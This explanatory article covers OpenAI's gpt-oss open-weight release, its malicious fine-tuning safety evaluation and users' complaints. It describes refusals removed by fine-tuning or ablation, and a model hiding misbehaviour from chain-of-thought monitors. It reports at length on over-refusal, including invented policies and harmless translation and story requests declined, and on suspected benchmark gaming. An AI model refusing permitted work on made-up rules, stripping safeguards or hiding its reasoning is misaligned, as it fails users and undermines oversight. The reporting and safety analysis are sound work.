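# OpenAI's gpt-oss models: the safety case for release and the complaints about refusals

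## March to July 2025: the promise of an open model and two delays

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are two language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. Anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware and alter them. OpenAI had not released a language model on those terms since GPT-2 in 2019, and it postponed this release twice, the second time citing safety tests. At the launch the company argued that the models stayed below its danger threshold even after its own staff had trained a copy for misuse. Many of the developers who downloaded them complained of something else: the models turned down harmless requests, knew little, and did better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.

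The numbers in the names are the models' approximate sizes in billions of parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller has 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop. Both are reasoning models. Before answering, they write out their working in a chain of thought that the user can read.

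### Open weights, open source and closed models

A language model predicts the next piece of text using billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions are good. Anyone with the trained weights and a modest amount of code to run them has the model.

Most people use language models through a website or an app. They type something in, a company's servers run the model, and text comes back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model in roughly these terms, and adds that the hidden procedure may include several models, as well as processing before and after them. Users cannot tell whether it does. The company can monitor traffic, ban accounts, add a filter overnight or retire the model.

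The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces) and enough code to run the model on any input. Users can then see the probability that the model assigns to every possible next piece of text, and they can run the model on their own computers without sending their questions to an outside company.

"Open source" is a stronger term than "open-weight", though people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, use the two interchangeably. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), which takes gpt-oss as its example, reserves "open source" for releases that include the source code and training data as well as the weights. gpt-oss does not qualify because, although its Apache 2.0 licence is among the most permissive, OpenAI did not release the training data or methods, as Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI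 launches its first open model in years*. The name is a little misleading, since "oss" ordinarily abbreviates "open-source software". Most well-known downloadable models are also open-weight rather than open source, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight. The label can matter in law, because the European Union's AI Act may exempt models under an open-source licence from some reporting duties.

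A company can fix a faulty model immediately if it runs only on the company's own servers. Once others have copies of the weights, however, the developer cannot withdraw them all or ensure that they receive safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The report also describes a broad consensus that open-weight releases should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. That standard is easier to meet once other developers have released similar models.

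### Fine-tuning and refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change its behaviour or add a skill. A veterinary practice might fine-tune a model on its old discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. Fine-tuning works just as well for removing behaviour the developer put in on purpose. By November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards or carry out harmful tasks.

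The main one of those safeguards is the refusal, in which the model declines a user's request. For example, a model asked how to get into a neighbour's house without leaving traces might reply that it can't help with that. Developers train models to refuse, and few people object to a refusal in this case.

Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of test questions for over-refusal, cites an example OpenAI had used, in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model that declines has reacted to the topic and missed the purpose. A single word can also trigger a refusal. The safety-testing platform *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program.

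Many people who run models at home gather on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's Llama models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied posts there and found that members wanted control over the model, privacy for their data and freedom to use it for anything they liked. They also valued being able to experiment without running up a bill. Members called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a model restricted for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Many used "uncensored" fine-tunes, versions trained not to refuse, for purposes including horror fiction and erotic role-play.

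These users had turned to open weights partly to get away from the filters on commercial services, so an open-weight model from OpenAI with the same restrictions built in was unlikely to appeal to them. A user on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, also complained in July 2025 that models refuse to translate subtitles because the subtitles mention violence, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces.

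### Why OpenAI came back to open weights

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its language models on its own servers, though it released some other systems openly, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. Meta adopted the open-weight approach with Llama in 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to the leading American models at a much lower cost.

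Soon afterwards a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", a phrase that became famous. He added that this was his personal view, that not everyone at the company shared it, and that a new open-source strategy was not the highest priority at the time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the answer on 2 February.

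Two months later it had become a product plan. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the change to demand from startups and developers, in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 April. Some customers wanted to fine-tune a model for a specialised task, or to run it on their own premises with full control of their data. This is a believable commercial reason that also fits what r/LocalLLaMA members wanted, but it doesn't explain the timing. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate for that. The Information, a technology news site, called DeepSeek the impetus for the release and noted that OpenAI also stood to gain goodwill from developers and from the US government for offering an alternative to Chinese models.

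There was demand for such an alternative. In July, the Interconnects newsletter post *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* said the best American open model was "maybe" Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and that three Chinese organisations had released clearly more useful models on looser terms. The post called for funding for open science projects in the United States and Europe. When OpenAI's models launched, Goldman quoted Altman as hoping the world would build on an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values".

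### From the announcement to the launch

Altman announced the model on X on 31 March 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* reported that the model would be able to reason and that OpenAI would first consult developers on how to make it useful. Fortune (2025) called the plan "a pretty big about-face" for a company that had just raised $40 billion. Altman later repeated the promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp (2025).

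Altman announced the first delay on 10 June, writing on X that the model would arrive "later this summer but not june". He said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time. The post, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) reproduced, did not mention safety.

A month later, on 10 July, the original version of The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) relayed a report that the model would appear the following week, with abilities similar to those of o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The next day Altman postponed it again. Accounts differ on the date because it was Friday 11 July in California but already the 12th further east. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", did not know how long that would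 take, and wanted to get it right because nobody can pull weights back once they are out. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, made the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI regularly deprecates, or retires, models on its own servers.

Phillips wrote in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, a report for the South China Morning Post, that the July announcement echoed a similar one from June. Both announcements pushed back the release date, but Altman gave safety as a reason only for the second delay.

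OpenAI released the models on 5 August, twenty-five days after the second postponement. Its launch statement described safety tests at some length but did not mention the delays.

### What lay behind the delays

Little besides Altman's word explains the June delay. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* pointed out in July that he had never explained the "amazing" result he gave as the reason, and advised readers not to get excited about marketing talk. The launch statement credits reinforcement learning (training by reward) and techniques that drew on OpenAI's most advanced internal models, a description too broad to identify the result.

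The July delay attracted more theories, and the most popular was that OpenAI was responding to Kimi K2. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, had released this open-weight model on 11 July, hours before Altman's post. K2 had a trillion parameters and scored well in coding, and Interconnects rated it the best open model available by a clear margin. In martinald's Hacker News thread *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (2025), a commenter guessed within the first hour that OpenAI's results were probably worse than K2's. Another suspected that OpenAI was using the time for "last minute benchmark hacking". Similar guesses appeared in a separate Hacker News discussion of K2, *Kimi k2 largest open source SOTA model?*.

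The Kimi theory is a guess based on the coincidence of dates and a plausible motive. That motive grew stronger as more Chinese models appeared during July. On 30 July, Willison (2025) listed them and voiced a suspicion that OpenAI had delayed its model partly to make it notably better than they were, but offered no inside information.

Two pieces of hearsay count against the theory. According to Interconnects, someone at OpenAI said the Kimi rumour was very likely untrue, though an employee would have had good reason to say so either way. On 13 July the AI engineer Yuchen Jin wrote on X that the rumour was fun but that OpenAI had found "a big issue just before release". Jin called the reason absurd but declined to give it. Gizmodo (2025), which reproduced the post, speculated that retraining might push the launch towards the autumn. The launch did not slip that far, so a full retraining from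 scratch is unlikely, but a smaller repair could have fitted into twenty-five days. Jin also said, correctly, that the model was much smaller than K2; gpt-oss-120b has about a ninth as many parameters.

The difference in size weakens the Kimi theory somewhat. A model that fits on one chip serves different people from one that a Hacker News user estimated needs about sixteen, though headline writers would have compared them anyway. Goldman reported that OpenAI declined at the launch to publish comparisons with Chinese models, which could support or weaken the theory. If OpenAI had spent the delay trying to beat those models, it would presumably have wanted to show the result if it had succeeded, but not if it had failed.

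A few commenters attributed the delay to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released that same week. One thought OpenAI was making last-minute changes to compete with it, and another thought OpenAI wanted to avoid looking like a competitor. Their only evidence was the timing, and the two explanations contradict each other.

The official explanation has better support but is not proven. OpenAI did carry out unusual safety tests before the release, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, then took the advice into account when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b. A period of 14 business days from 11 July would end on 31 July, five days before the launch. That timing fits the official explanation, but METR does not date its review, which may have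 begun well before the July announcement. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the tests caused the delay. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI may have had safety work to finish and also been relieved not to launch in the same week as K2.

Some developers thought the stated reason was absurd regardless of the dates. One in martinald's thread called it "pointless security theatre", since the community had long known how to strip safeguards out of a model. Another said that no serious engineer would delay for safety, because ablation, a technique that disables the parts of a model responsible for refusing, undoes any safety training. They were right that refusals are easy to remove. That is a reason not to rely on refusals, but it doesn't show how much harm the model could help with once they are gone. To find that out, OpenAI had to remove the refusals itself and test the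 model before releasing the weights.

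## August 2025: OpenAI's safety case for release

When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it also published its reasons for releasing the weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) covers the models' design, safety training and test scores. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss for misuse and what that copy could then do.

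The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and resell both models. The larger model fits in 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one in 16, because OpenAI stores most of the weights at about four bits each. Both also need little computation for their size, since they use only a few parts of the network on any given piece of text. The larger model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time.

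### The safety training

Safety work began with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of pieces of text. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of that text, especially hazardous biological knowledge, with the filters it had used for GPT-4o. According to Wallace and colleagues, it also cut several biology datasets by about half. A model can't pass on what it never learned, and an attacker should find it harder to restore that knowledge than to stop a model from refusing.

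There is little evidence that filtering the biology data worked. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers and whose biology data the company had not filtered in the same way. After training both models not to refuse, they found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the filtered documents, but they also list doing so among the things that might make the model more dangerous.

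After pretraining, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models using deliberative alignment, which it had already used for o3, its strongest reasoning model that spring. This method teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. If asked about picking locks, for example, the model should work out in its chain of thought which rule applies and whether the request breaks it before helping or declining.

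OpenAI also trained the models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions to follow when they conflict. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss can write a system message, whose standing instructions outrank anything a user types. This matters more for an open-weight model than for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's filters and account bans don't apply to downloaded copies and whoever hosts the model has to supply replacements. The training worked less well than for o4-mini. In one test, where a user tries to make the model say a phrase that the system message forbids, gpt-oss-120b passed 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

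OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought, because its earlier research had found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" can teach it to hide them and misbehave anyway. Developers can monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it may contain material that would never appear in an answer. In an example OpenAI gave at the launch, the model was instructed not to say "5" in any form. It wrote "5" repeatedly in its chain of thought, then counted for the user up to four "and then about 4.9". OpenAI advised developers not to show raw reasoning to their users.

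### A copy trained for misuse

OpenAI planned its tests on the assumption that attackers would train the models to stop refusing. Before release, it asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help they could not otherwise get in making a known biological threat. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a product it launched in July 2025, as High, and had judged o3 to be below that threshold.

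For malicious fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, put the cost of renting chips for the larger model's original training run at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. That is also a seven-figure sum, so the imagined attacker lacks the expertise and data to build such a model more than the money. OpenAI ran the experiments on its own training system, which few real attackers could match.

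Wallace and colleagues easily removed the refusals by fine-tuning. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell close to 0%, and the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of advanced science. On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released version would have badly underestimated the model's knowledge.

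The copy did less well on four internal biology tests. It scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people in a field rarely write down, and below o3 on the other three. Those scores come from a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the card's results, which are for the release version, o3 leads on tacit knowledge too.

Compared with human experts, the models were weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On published protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI also had PhD scientists write up procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online, then introduce errors. On these, every model scored below 36.4%, the score that the best fifth of experts reached. OpenAI cited this weakness as a reason for placing the model below High, and also cited the limited use of a text-only model when laboratory work depends on seeing things.

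The hacking results are harder to dispute. OpenAI tested the copy trained for hacking on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. It scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional-level ones. OpenAI also had it plan and carry out a full attack on each of five simulated networks. Without hints, neither it nor any other model OpenAI tried completed any of them.

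Extra training hardly helped with hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that reaching a 75% success rate on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. They thought someone searching open-source code for flaws in private might manage that, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

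OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The argument relied largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High and which was mostly stronger than the fine-tuned model. This is convincing for hacking, where o3 was well below High. In biology, o3 was close to High, and the argument depended heavily on one kind of test. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA, the test based on published protocols.

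It is also uncertain whether the fine-tuned copy ranked below o3. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from new biotechnology, tested the copy for OpenAI. In the card, OpenAI reports that it remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", but Wallace and colleagues describe the two as comparable on average. The accounts may differ because the card also covers manual probing and longer design tasks, while the paper reports four automated tests. If the copy did equal o3, its safety margin was no larger than o3's, which OpenAI has not published.

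### What the release added

On marginal risk, OpenAI said the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. Wallace and colleagues were slightly more cautious, saying it might add a small amount of new capability. Their fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model they tested. On the unpublished protocols, even the ordinary version did significantly better than its rivals. On most of the other tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary version.

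OpenAI first compared the fine-tuned copy with DeepSeek's R1. On SecureBio's automated tests, the copy scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with web browsing. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 then came out during the evaluation. OpenAI added both to its own comparisons and found them competitive with the fine-tuned copy, but SecureBio had already finished its work and tested neither. Kimi K2 came out the day Altman postponed the release for the second time. The delay strengthened the case for release, whether or not OpenAI intended that, because the model added less to the biology capability already available in open-weight models in August than it would have in June.

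The comparison was also unequal, because OpenAI trained its own model for misuse but not the rival models. An attacker could fine-tune Kimi K2 too, so the rivals' scores understate what those models could do if misused, and the true gap between them and gpt-oss is probably smaller than measured. This helps OpenAI's argument about marginal risk, but it is less reassuring about open-weight models as a whole, since OpenAI had not measured the worst case for those already released.

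Test scores also don't measure how convenient a model is to use. Mowshowitz thought one of the biology charts showed a "potentially substantial jump". He noted that gpt-oss is much faster, cheaper and easier to run than the far larger Kimi K2, though he wasn't sure how much a malicious user would care. Wallace and colleagues listed ease of fine-tuning and running among the factors they had not accounted for.

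Marginal risk has a further weakness as a standard. If each developer may go slightly beyond the most capable open-weight model, a series of small steps can lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in a single step. Mowshowitz raised this problem, as did Wallace and colleagues, who concluded that developers must also consider absolute risk. When *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, its abstract still relied on comparisons with o3 and with other open-weight models, and described the net new harm as "limited". Only the High threshold guards against this accumulation of risk, so its placement matters a good deal.

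### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its fine-tuning method. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

OpenAI changed its experiments in response to some of these proposals, adding training data on faulty protocols and building the test with unpublished protocols. Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it was a poor match for real laboratory work. OpenAI declined, saying this would leave a major gap.

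METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and counted five of its six urgent ones as implemented. It reported that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 17, though METR's own table adds up to eight. The most important disagreement is over the remaining urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check the model's scores but can't tell how close it came to crossing those thresholds.

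METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's review would not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Under the nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI also had to approve METR's account, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to how the draft and published paper differed on the thresholds. METR said its conclusions had not changed.

Mowshowitz reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High. Greenblatt's estimate for o3 was 35%, which matters because OpenAI's argument relied on gpt-oss being weaker than o3, and that proves little if o3 was itself High. He accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models at biology, but considered the overall level of risk more important. He still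 tentatively favoured the release, partly because it would help safety researchers.

Other readers doubted that written tests could show whether the models were dangerous. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that much of the skill in lab work is physical, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample. If that skill is the main obstacle for a novice, a high score on a written test overstates the danger.

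Even critics of OpenAI praised the process. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, credited OpenAI with fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had rejected. He also recalled that OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, had not kept the promise and had later quietly dropped it. The open-weight model therefore got a test that the company's stronger closed models did not always get. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes for outsiders who found new safety problems after the launch.

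### Chinese labs and the models' outputs

Mowshowitz thought the release was "a huge mistake" even apart from the risk of misuse. His main worry was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on text written by another. gpt-oss writes out its full reasoning, so a Chinese lab could generate as much reasoning text as it liked and learn how OpenAI's models work through problems. He expected a rush of Chinese models built this way, followed by claims that China was catching up and that American export controls on chips had failed.

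A commenter on LessWrong replied that Chinese labs had no reason to bother. The commenter said Alibaba already had an open-weight model that matched gpt-oss-120b on the benchmarks where gpt-oss looked good and was much more dependable on everything else. The commenter added that Alibaba had its own methods for producing training data and wouldn't want text from a model as unreliable as gpt-oss. Mowshowitz had already conceded that nobody would build on the models if they weren't good enough.

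Researchers later used the outputs to train other models. *Learning to Reason* (2025) compares 12-billion-parameter models trained on reasoning from gpt-oss with others trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b as the standard teacher for Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, with R1 and a large Qwen model as alternatives. The outputs were evidently good enough for some researchers to choose them when strong Chinese teachers were available, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the data would be useful. It doesn't show that a Chinese lab built a major model with the data, or that the gap between the countries narrowed as a result.

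### What the safety scores counted

For everyday use of the models, without tampering, OpenAI reported a "not_unsafe" score, the share of responses that a grading model judged not to break OpenAI's content policies. On the older and easier set of forbidden requests, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in every category. On jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing, it scored between 0.979 and 0.993, about the same as o4-mini.

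A newer set, with longer conversations closer to real use, separated the models more clearly. These are four of its eleven categories:

| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.695 | 0.745 |
| Non-violent illicit advice | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.573 |
| Violent illicit advice | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.633 |
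| Self-harm instructions | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.735 |

gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in most categories, which supports OpenAI's claim that the open models met the same safety standard as its closed ones. But the metric counts only harmful answers. A model that refused every request, including a request for a soup recipe, would score a perfect 1.000 throughout.

OpenAI had measured the opposite error, refusing harmless requests, in its April system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The card's "not_overrefuse" score measures how often a model complies with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. o1 scored 0.86, o3 0.84 and o4-mini 0.81, so o4-mini failed on nearly one harmless request in five. The gpt-oss card gives no over-refusal rate for either model.

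## August 2025: complaints about refusals, thin knowledge and benchmark gaming

Users began posting examples of over-refusal within a day of the launch. Teortaxes, an X user quoted in Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions, wrote that "there's not much in there besides SAFETY and stem benchmaxing". The main complaints were that the models turned down harmless requests, knew little outside science and mathematics, and seemed tuned to do well on known tests. Other people who tried them that week thought they were excellent. People disagreed partly because they wanted different things, and partly because faulty software made the same model perform worse in some places than in others.

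### Refusals that users could watch

Anyone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer can read its full chain of thought, whereas ChatGPT showed users only a summary. OpenAI trained the models to reason about safety policies before answering, so the chain of thought often shows a model searching for a rule. The model has to recall the rules from training rather than read them, and it can get them wrong. A policy quoted in the chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI wrote such a policy.

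Sherveen Mashayekhi, another user in Mowshowitz's roundup, typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and couldn't get the model to name the song. It came up with many other songs but avoided the right one, and it wouldn't run a web search containing the lyrics. Similarly, the model attributed a line from Eminem's "Lose Yourself" to "I Want You Back" and "Piano Man". OpenAI has an obvious reason to stop its models reproducing copyrighted lyrics, but naming a song doesn't reproduce its lyrics, so the model seems to have applied a real policy too broadly.

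A Hacker News user had a similar experience when asking the larger model to translate a chapter of a science fiction novel. The model refused, citing its rule against sexual content involving minors. The user split the book into smaller and smaller pieces and traced the refusal to a two-sentence romantic remark about two 17-year-old characters, which the user considered entirely innocent. The user objected to how the model applied the rule, not to OpenAI having one. The user also said the model sometimes broke off during casual talk about everyday life and replaced whole paragraphs with placeholder characters. This could be a refusal or a software fault.

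In other cases the model probably made up the rule. On Hugging Face, the site where most people download open-weight models, Theodophilus described asking for a fantasy story of 40,000 tokens in a post titled *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens due to openai policies*. Tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text, and 40,000 of them make roughly 30,000 words, well under the maximum output of 131,072 tokens that OpenAI advertises. After two minutes of reasoning, the model concluded that it had to follow a policy on "Excessively Long Output". It quoted a limit of 5,000 characters, then added, "This is not exactly but something like that." It also estimated the story at 300,000 words, ten times too many. It declined to write the story in one go and offered to write it in parts.

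Theodophilus thought OpenAI had left in old policies from its online service, where long answers cost the company money. But the supposed rule changed from one sentence to the next, which suggests that the model was making it up. A later comment supports this. The commenter reported that a version with its refusals removed behaved better but still got confused, because it assumed it didn't have room for such a long answer. So part of the problem was that the model underestimated how much it could write, then cited a policy to justify refusing. One person defended the refusal as "a feature, not a bug" because nobody needs hundreds of pages of machine-written fiction. Another replied that they had the same problem and were still looking for a way round it.

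On 6 August, busssard (2025) reported in *OpenAI OSS Model Policy Contains Directions on Rokos Basilisk* asking the model for a limerick about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. The model's reasoning referred to a policy section called "Basilisk" and gave several versions of what it banned, including any discussion of hypothetical harmful AI, only instructions for building such an AI, and anything that "leads to increased fear". busssard didn't say whether the model wrote the limerick. A user called Henry posted another apparent rule, that the assistant "must refuse to simulate or emulate a specific named brain scan". OpenAI is unlikely to have written a policy on brain emulation, since the technology did not exist.

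Some refusals followed rules that OpenAI almost certainly intended. Erotic role-play is the clearest example, and some of the anger about "censorship" was probably about that. On Hacker News, a user called wmf noticed that many people on X were complaining that gpt-oss couldn't be customised or had "no soul", but that none of them said what they were trying to do. It was fair to suspect that they wanted erotic role-play, but that doesn't explain the cases above. Another Hacker News user, who often discusses sex, said the filters also interfered with summarising chats, rewriting emails and translating.

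People who object to an intended rule disagree with OpenAI about what the model should do. But when the model misapplies a rule or invents one, OpenAI presumably doesn't want the refusal either. The anonymous LessWrong commenter who had doubted that Chinese labs would want the models' outputs said that gpt-oss sometimes made up implausible restrictions and sometimes reasoned confusedly about plausible ones.

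The examples in these threads are good evidence that the model made these mistakes, but they don't show how often. People post a refusal because it is funny or infuriating and leave out the ordinary answers that came before it, and nobody in the threads worked out a refusal rate.

### Whether removable refusals are worth having

Many users thought the refusals protected nobody, because a skilled attacker can train them away, as OpenAI's own researchers had done before the launch. On this view, the burden falls almost entirely on honest users who run the model as downloaded. Theodophilus added that pointless restrictions encourage ordinary people to switch to versions with every refusal removed, including the useful ones.

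Most people never modify a model. They use it through an app or website that someone else runs, where the default behaviour still applies. OpenAI says in the model card that the models follow its safety policies by default and that developers may need to add safeguards. Some of those developers want a cautious model. NitpickLawyer, a commenter in emschwartz's Hacker News thread *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, pointed out that hobbyists may want freedom, but a business running a support chatbot would rather have one that is a little useless than one that insults customers.

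Mowshowitz defended strict defaults on different grounds. He argued that people who hold the weights have more ways to attack a model's defences, so its developer must either make those defences more annoying or give up early, as he thought most open-weight developers do. This argument is reasonable for attacks that rely on clever prompts but much weaker for fine-tuning.

I think the reply shows that default refusals have a use, but it doesn't justify the refusals people were complaining about. Being unable to name a song doesn't make a support chatbot any better, and splitting a fantasy story into instalments doesn't hinder attackers.

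### Thin knowledge

The complaint that the models knew little is easier to check, because OpenAI had tested their knowledge with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model card reports the percentage of questions each model got right and the percentage it got wrong, which it calls the hallucination rate. The two don't add up to 100% because a model can also decline to answer. The last column of the table shows the remainder.

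| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |

An ideal model with the same knowledge as gpt-oss-120b would get 16.8% right and decline the rest. Instead, gpt-oss-120b almost always guessed. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 94% of the time, compared with 98% for o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b. The LessWrong commenter was right that gpt-oss was "ignorant about its own ignorance". But on this test gpt-oss-120b was no worse in that respect than o4-mini, even though it knew less.

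For their own demonstration, the commenter asked two models who Zvi Mowshowitz is. He is a blogger and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which is about twice the size of gpt-oss-120b, got the outline right but made up some details. gpt-oss-120b described a board-game reviewer with a doctorate from the University of Texas, and credited him with designing a game called *Möb*. The commenter tried each model only once, but said the result was typical.

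A user called phil111, also in Mowshowitz's roundup, thought the scores overstated the smaller model's knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 27b and Mistral Small 24b, which are slightly larger, score between 10 and 12 on SimpleQA, less than twice gpt-oss-20b's 6.7. The user put the real gap in broad knowledge at about a factor of ten, arguing that nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's correct answers came from science and academic subjects. phil111 gave no breakdown to support this, but it matches the general impression that the models were weakest on popular culture.

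Users had several theories about why the models' general knowledge was thin. phil111 believed OpenAI had deliberately removed it so that the free models wouldn't compete with ChatGPT. Kalomaze suspected that the company had avoided ordinary web text because of copyright. Neither had any evidence from inside OpenAI. The model card says only that the training text focused on "STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

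In emschwartz's thread, diggan didn't think this was a defect, and asked why a model should memorise details that might change within days when it could learn to look them up. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a web browser partly for this reason. Teortaxes questioned whether a model that knows so little can tell when it needs to look something up. The SimpleQA results aren't encouraging, since the model nearly always answered anyway. Someone running gpt-oss on a laptop without internet can't use the browser.

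Users also complained about the model's performance in languages other than English. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one user said that its translations into Arabic and Persian were poor and that smaller models such as Gemma did better. Another asked for a definition in German and got a mixture of German, English and stray symbols, followed by an apology and several more failed attempts. A third, however, said the model worked perfectly in Russian. OpenAI had trained it mostly on English, which could explain clumsy German but is a less convincing explanation for such garbled output, which may have come from a faulty installation.

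### The "Phi-5" argument

The title of emschwartz's thread came from *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, an essay by Sean Goedecke, an engineer who works on AI at GitHub. Goedecke offered a single explanation for the thin knowledge, the refusals and the high test scores. He compared gpt-oss with Phi, a series of small models that Microsoft trained on carefully chosen textbooks and synthetic data, meaning text written by other models.

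Synthetic data costs more than text from the web, but the developer controls what is in it. Goedecke argued that a developer generating its own training text would be foolish not to include problems like those in the popular benchmarks. The model then does well on the benchmarks because it was trained on similar problems. A model trained on broad data picks up the same skills by accident, along with many others that the benchmarks don't measure. According to Goedecke, each Phi release brought impressive scores and great enthusiasm, then disappointment in use.

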